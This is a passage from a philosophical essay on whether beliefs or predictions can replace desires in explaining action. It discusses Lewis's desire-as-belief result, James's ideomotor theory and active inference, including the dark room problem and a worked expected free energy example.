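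Hájek and Pettit use a similar idea to save the original equation. Suppose that when someone says "A is good", she means "I approve of A". The proposition she expresses then depends on her state of mind and may change as she learns things. Lewis's proof assumes that the proposition stays the same while its probability changes, so the proof does not apply.

He foresaw this escape and thought it too easy, while Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy escape can still succeed. But it may support the Humean instead. If believing that the move is good is believing that one approves of it, a Humean can say that the approval is the desire and the belief is only about that desire. The escape is more useful with "right" in place of "good". A right act might be the one that does most good in expectation, given the agent's own probabilities. The content of a belief about which act is right would then change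 with those probabilities, but the belief would not be about approval.

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) keeps both the equation and the invariance rule by separating propositions about facts from propositions about value. It treats a possible world as a pair, with one part for facts and one for value. If the two parts are independent, purely factual news doesn't change the probability that the move is good. In the example, the friend's message caused the trouble because it mixed fact and value.

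People sometimes learn about value from facts, though. If the sister is careful and moves only when a move would suit her, then the fact that she is moving is evidence that the move is good. Bradley and List accept that such correlations exist, but argue that in these cases we have no reason to insist on invariance. When the woman learns that her sister is going to Leeds, she should become more confident that the move is good.

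*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) strengthens Lewis's result but suggests that it might apply only to highly idealised agents. In any case, the result has little bearing on what causes action. As Stefánsson and Bradley observe, a Humean can accept that rationality requires our desires to match our beliefs about what is good. Such a match would not show that the beliefs produce the desires, since wanting something can also make us think it good. And if the match is not exact, a belief that something is good could still produce a desire of a different strength.

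### What gives the belief its effect

The mechanism thesis holds whether or not the Humean thesis is true. Suppose the Humean thesis is false, and the voter's belief about Meane moved her without a separate desire. A listless colleague could hold the same belief and not bother to vote, so the two must differ in how the belief connects with the rest of the person. An engineer who wanted to build an agent like the voter would have to add a part that makes this connection, as she did for the robot with "I should go left" in its store. She would also need a way to settle what the agent does when it believes two incompatible acts are both good. If the Humean thesis is true, the agent still needs the mechanism, but the mechanism needs a desire as well as a belief before it starts anything.

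A Humean might object that the added part is a standing desire to do what is good. Whether it is depends on what counts as a desire. If every disposition to act on a belief counts, the Humean thesis adds little to the mechanism thesis, and Nagel and Dancy would have no reason to deny it. If a desire must also direct attention and bring feelings such as delight or anxiety, as Sinhababu's account implies, then the added part need not be a desire, because an engineer could build a machine that acts on its judgments about what is good without those effects.

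## Whether predictions can replace desires

Predictions, like beliefs about what is good, might be able to replace desires. An agent would then act by predicting what it will do or sense and making the prediction true. William James proposed an early theory of this kind in 1890, in a chapter on the will reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology. According to his theory of *ideomotor action*, the idea of a movement, or of its effects, produces the movement unless another idea prevents it.

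James noticed that he brushed dust from his sleeve while talking without deciding to, and that after dinner he went on eating nuts and raisins because he saw them in the dish. His main example was getting out of bed on a freezing morning. A man may lie there for an hour telling himself that he must get up, while thoughts of the warm bed and the cold room keep him where he is. Then he starts daydreaming about the day ahead and forgets the warmth and the cold. When the thought that he must get up returns, nothing opposes it, and he finds that he has got up.

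James concluded that we do not have to add "something dynamic" to a thought to get a movement. This sounds like a denial that information is inert, but his theory is about ideas of movements and their effects, not factual information in general. The rat's information that there is food in the left arm is not an idea of turning left. James also explained the power of such an idea by its association with the nerves that start the movement, and that association is a control mechanism. (In patients who use whatever objects they see, such associations may lack their usual restraint.)

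The theory also has to explain which idea a rat acts on when it could turn either way. James thought that ideas block or reinforce one another, and that some move us far more than others. Ideas of pleasure, pain or something close at hand usually move us strongly, while abstract or distant considerations have little effect. Two people with the same ideas could therefore act differently because the strength of those ideas differed between them, and we would normally call that a difference in what they want.

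### How a prediction can move a hand

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed *active inference*, which gives predictions a similar power and adds a mathematical theory. It belongs to *predictive processing*, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and tries to reduce the *prediction error*, the mismatch between prediction and signal. As Yon, Heyes and Press explain in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), the brain can do this through perception, by changing its predictions to fit the signals, or through action, by changing the body or the world so that the signals fit its predictions.

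Suppose a woman's hand is by her side and a mug is 30 centimetres away. According to the theory, her brain starts the reach by predicting the sensations she would have if her hand were already at the mug. The prediction is false, so it produces an error, and reflexes reduce the error by moving her arm.

Her brain could also remove the error by accepting that her hand is by her side. Which happens depends on *precision*, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or a signal based on how reliable it estimates each to be. In a simple version, the brain estimates her hand's position by averaging the prediction (30 centimetres) and the signal (0), weighted by their precision. With equal weights, the estimate is 15 centimetres. If the prediction has nine times the weight of the signal, the estimate is 27 centimetres. The signal then hardly changes the prediction, and most of the error remains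 until the arm moves.

The philosopher Andy Clark argued in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape the brain's predictions, so a single kind of state serves as both belief and desire. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, likewise hold that goals and predictions are not essentially different. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry, and so expects to press the lever. The Humean thesis would then be false, because there would be no separate desires for beliefs to depend on.

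### The dark room

An agent whose only aim is to avoid prediction error should seemingly find a dark, silent, empty room and stay there, because nothing in the room would contradict its predictions. Philosophers call this the *dark room problem*.

Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that the objection misunderstands surprise. Mathematically, an event's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability under the agent's own model. Suppose a woman's model gives a probability of 0.5 to spending the week at work and 0.001 to spending it in an empty dark room. The surprise is 0.69 for the week at work and 6.9 for the week in the room, however uniform the darkness is. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same point and adds that evolution and learning both shape what an agent finds surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*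 points out that a bat might find the room much less surprising than a person would.

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone accept that this reply gives the agent a reason to leave, but object that it makes the theory too flexible. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not linger in them, we can just as easily say that people dance because they predict that they will not stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people who talk to themselves are reinforcing their own behaviour. Noam Chomsky replied that such claims are either false or so loose that they could explain anything.

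As with rewards, such a prediction explains behaviour only if some state inside the agent corresponds to it. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that their theory can be tested. They argue that it yields definite predictions about what an animal will do once a scientist has specified its body, its surroundings and the states it initially expects to be in. This answers the objection that the theory is trivial if scientists can specify those expectations before they see the behaviour.

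Van de Cruys and colleagues call the necessary predictions "optimistic". An animal keeps expecting normal blood sugar throughout a famine, and this expectation makes it search for food. They cite depression as a sign that optimism is useful, because depression seems to combine a more realistic outlook with less motivation.

In a second rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room to keep the occupant's body in perfect condition. Most people would still leave. If they leave because they also predict walks and meals with friends, those predictions are optimistic only because people want these things. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone conclude that the theory has reintroduced desires under another name.

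A supporter of active inference can reply that "optimistic" is only an observer's description, because the brain can act on a prediction without classifying it as good, just as a thermostat can maintain 20 degrees without regarding that temperature as pleasant. But this comparison suggests that the prediction works like the thermostat's setting, which is a desire-like state, rather than like its temperature reading.

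Sun and Firestone's other example is harder to answer. A woman going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to watch her. If predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make her drink more. Supporters could say that only precise predictions about the body's own sensations move the muscles, and that her forecast is not one of these. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that one prediction about her drinking can cause it while another only forecasts it.

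Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, offer a different solution to the dark room problem. They argue that an agent that minimises its prediction error over the long term will explore, because what it learns outside the room will improve its later predictions. Sun and Firestone object that people also replay favourite songs, which teach them little, and that a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip despite having little time left to benefit from better predictions.

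### Changing the prediction instead of the world

An agent that has left the dark room still needs a reason to act on a prediction error rather than revise the prediction. The philosopher Colin Klein made this point in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018). A thirsty man who predicts that he is drinking can remove the error by finding water, but he could more easily stop predicting that he is drinking.

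One solution is to make some predictions impossible to revise. Suppose the man has the fixed prediction "I drink when I am thirsty". He will look for water, but he will also drink when he learns that the water is contaminated or when he is keeping a religious fast. We could add exceptions for bad water, fasts and hunger strikes, but he cannot have been born with a list of every exception he will need. If he can learn exceptions from experience in the ordinary way, a long thirst without water might teach him that he does not drink when he is thirsty.

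In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum report Klein's view that separate desires make this case much simpler to explain. The man learns that the tap water is contaminated and comes to prefer bottled water, while his other beliefs stay the same. In a comment on Sun and Firestone's article, Klein adds that brains have limited space, speed and energy, so a theory of motivation must describe something a brain could do within those limits, as well as fit the behaviour.

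Clark answers that precision shifts with circumstances. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than her predictions about her body. This avoids the list of exceptions, but it changes what precision is. If precision measures only reliability, she has no obvious reason to lower the precision of predictions about her body, since she has eaten nearly every day of her life. But if precision rises because the strike matters to her, it also reflects what she wants.

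Yon and colleagues raise a different problem, about the reaching hand. Precision is "zero-sum" in these models, so giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the senses. While the woman's brain estimates that her hand is 27 centimetres from her side, it cannot also use that estimate to track where her hand really is. Yet people can correct a reach in mid-movement when something unexpectedly disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* takes up the same objection for speech. A second prediction that tracked the hand while the first directed it would solve the problem, but the brain would then have one belief-like state and one desire-like state.

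Yon and colleagues also mention that people with drug addictions can expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. This is weaker evidence against the proposal, because a supporter could say that such a person precisely predicts taking the drug but does not predict enjoying it.

### Scoring possible futures

Since 2015, Friston and his colleagues have also used a version of the theory in which the agent compares possible courses of action, or policies, before it acts. It gives each policy a score called its *expected free energy*, and lower scores are better:

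expected free energy = − (expected information gain) − (expected log probability of the outcomes under the preferred distribution)

The *information gain* is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world by following the policy. The *preferred distribution* assigns high probabilities to the outcomes the agent seeks. To calculate the last term, the agent takes the logarithm of each outcome's probability under this distribution and averages the logarithms, weighting each by how likely the policy is to lead to that outcome. The formula therefore uses two sets of probabilities, one for what the agent thinks would happen and another for what it prefers. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) discusses four formulations of the expected free energy and notes that the literature does not clearly identify one as the definition from which the others follow.

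Suppose the rat at the junction has a preferred distribution of 0.8 for food, 0.1 for water and 0.1 for nothing. It still thinks the left arm holds food with probability 0.8 and the right arm holds water with probability 0.6. We can assume it would learn nothing from a visit, so the information gain is zero. For going left, the last expectation is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.64. The table gives this expectation for each course of action under this preferred distribution and two others.

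| Preferred probabilities | Go left | Go right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 0.8, water 0.1, nothing 0.1 | −0.64 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Food 0.1, water 0.8, nothing 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.05 | −2.30 |
| One third each | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

The expected free energy is the same number without the minus sign, so with the same information the first rat does best by going left and the second by going right. No single course scores best for the third rat, just as with equal utilities.

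The preferred distribution plays the same role here as a set of utilities. We can convert any utilities into preferred probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing by the total. A rat that assigns a utility of 1 each to food and water and 0 to getting neither has preferred probabilities of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Many of these models also select policies by the exponential choice rule, which would give this rat the same chances of going left, going right or staying as it had with the original utilities. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) draw a similar connection with reinforcement learning in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, treating expected free energy as the negative of a value function.

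The theory differs from ordinary expected utility because it includes information gain. Suppose the junction also has a closed box that is equally likely to be empty or to contain a stone, and the rat does not care about stones. Looking inside would give an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69. For the rat with equal preferences, looking in the box has an expected free energy of 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41, which is better than any other option. In standard decision theory, knowing what is in the box would be valuable only if it might improve a later choice.

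The rat looks in the box, even though it has no preference among the outcomes, because the formula gives it an interest in learning. Information alone doesn't make it look. If an engineer changed the sign of the formula's first term, a rat with the same beliefs and the same equal preferences would avoid the box.

### A belief that evidence does not revise

Friston and colleagues describe the preferred distribution as a prior belief about what the agent will experience. According to a textbook passage that Junker and colleagues quote, a preference for a course of action "becomes simply a belief" about what the agent expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that in this mathematics a "belief" is just a probability distribution. Whether it works as a belief in the everyday sense depends on how the rest of the agent uses it.

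In the usual models, the agent stores what it has learned about its surroundings separately from its preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in a world where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Similarly, if the rat finds the left arm empty on a hundred visits, it stops expecting food there, but its preferred probability for food remains 0.8. If the rat revised that number like its other beliefs, it would come to "prefer" finding nothing and would be content to stay in an empty maze.

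Junker and colleagues therefore distinguish two theories that share a name. The older one tries to replace desires with optimistic predictions, and it faces Klein's problem. The newer one explains planning and choice better, but its preferred outcomes guide what the agent does and do not change with the agent's beliefs about the world, so they are effectively desires. The newer theory is compatible with the Humean thesis but does not prove it, because a different agent might form its preferences from its beliefs.

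Preferences can change in active inference, and Van de Cruys and colleagues regard this as a strength of the theory. A child who thinks of herself as brilliant at mathematics may discover that she is not, and her goal then becomes an ordinary belief about her ability. The example shows that evidence can revise a goal, but not that it must do so in the way it revises other beliefs, since another child could learn the same fact and work harder. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* observes that the preferred distribution stays constant during a run in most models, so the question does not arise in them. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that researchers have largely overlooked how to specify this distribution and how the choice affects what an agent infers and learns. The theory therefore explains how an agent pursues its preferences in more detail than how it acquires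 them.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, defend the theory but think its supporters have left something out. They ask why an agent could not register a large, precise error about not eating ice cream and do nothing. In their view, the error leads someone to act only because eating ice cream matters to her, and they explain this by *affect*, a sensitivity to what is good or bad for her continued way of life. But one can also ask why an agent could not have this sensitivity and still do nothing, since Schmidt and colleagues' patients seem to have reacted to the prospect of money without working harder for it.

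Active inference also needs a mechanism that turns scores into movement. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) describes the agent as inferring which policy it is following, predicting its own behaviour and checking the prediction against its senses. But the agent's beliefs about its policies are still distinct from the states through which it acts on the world, so a robot rat with disconnected motors could infer that it was going left without moving.
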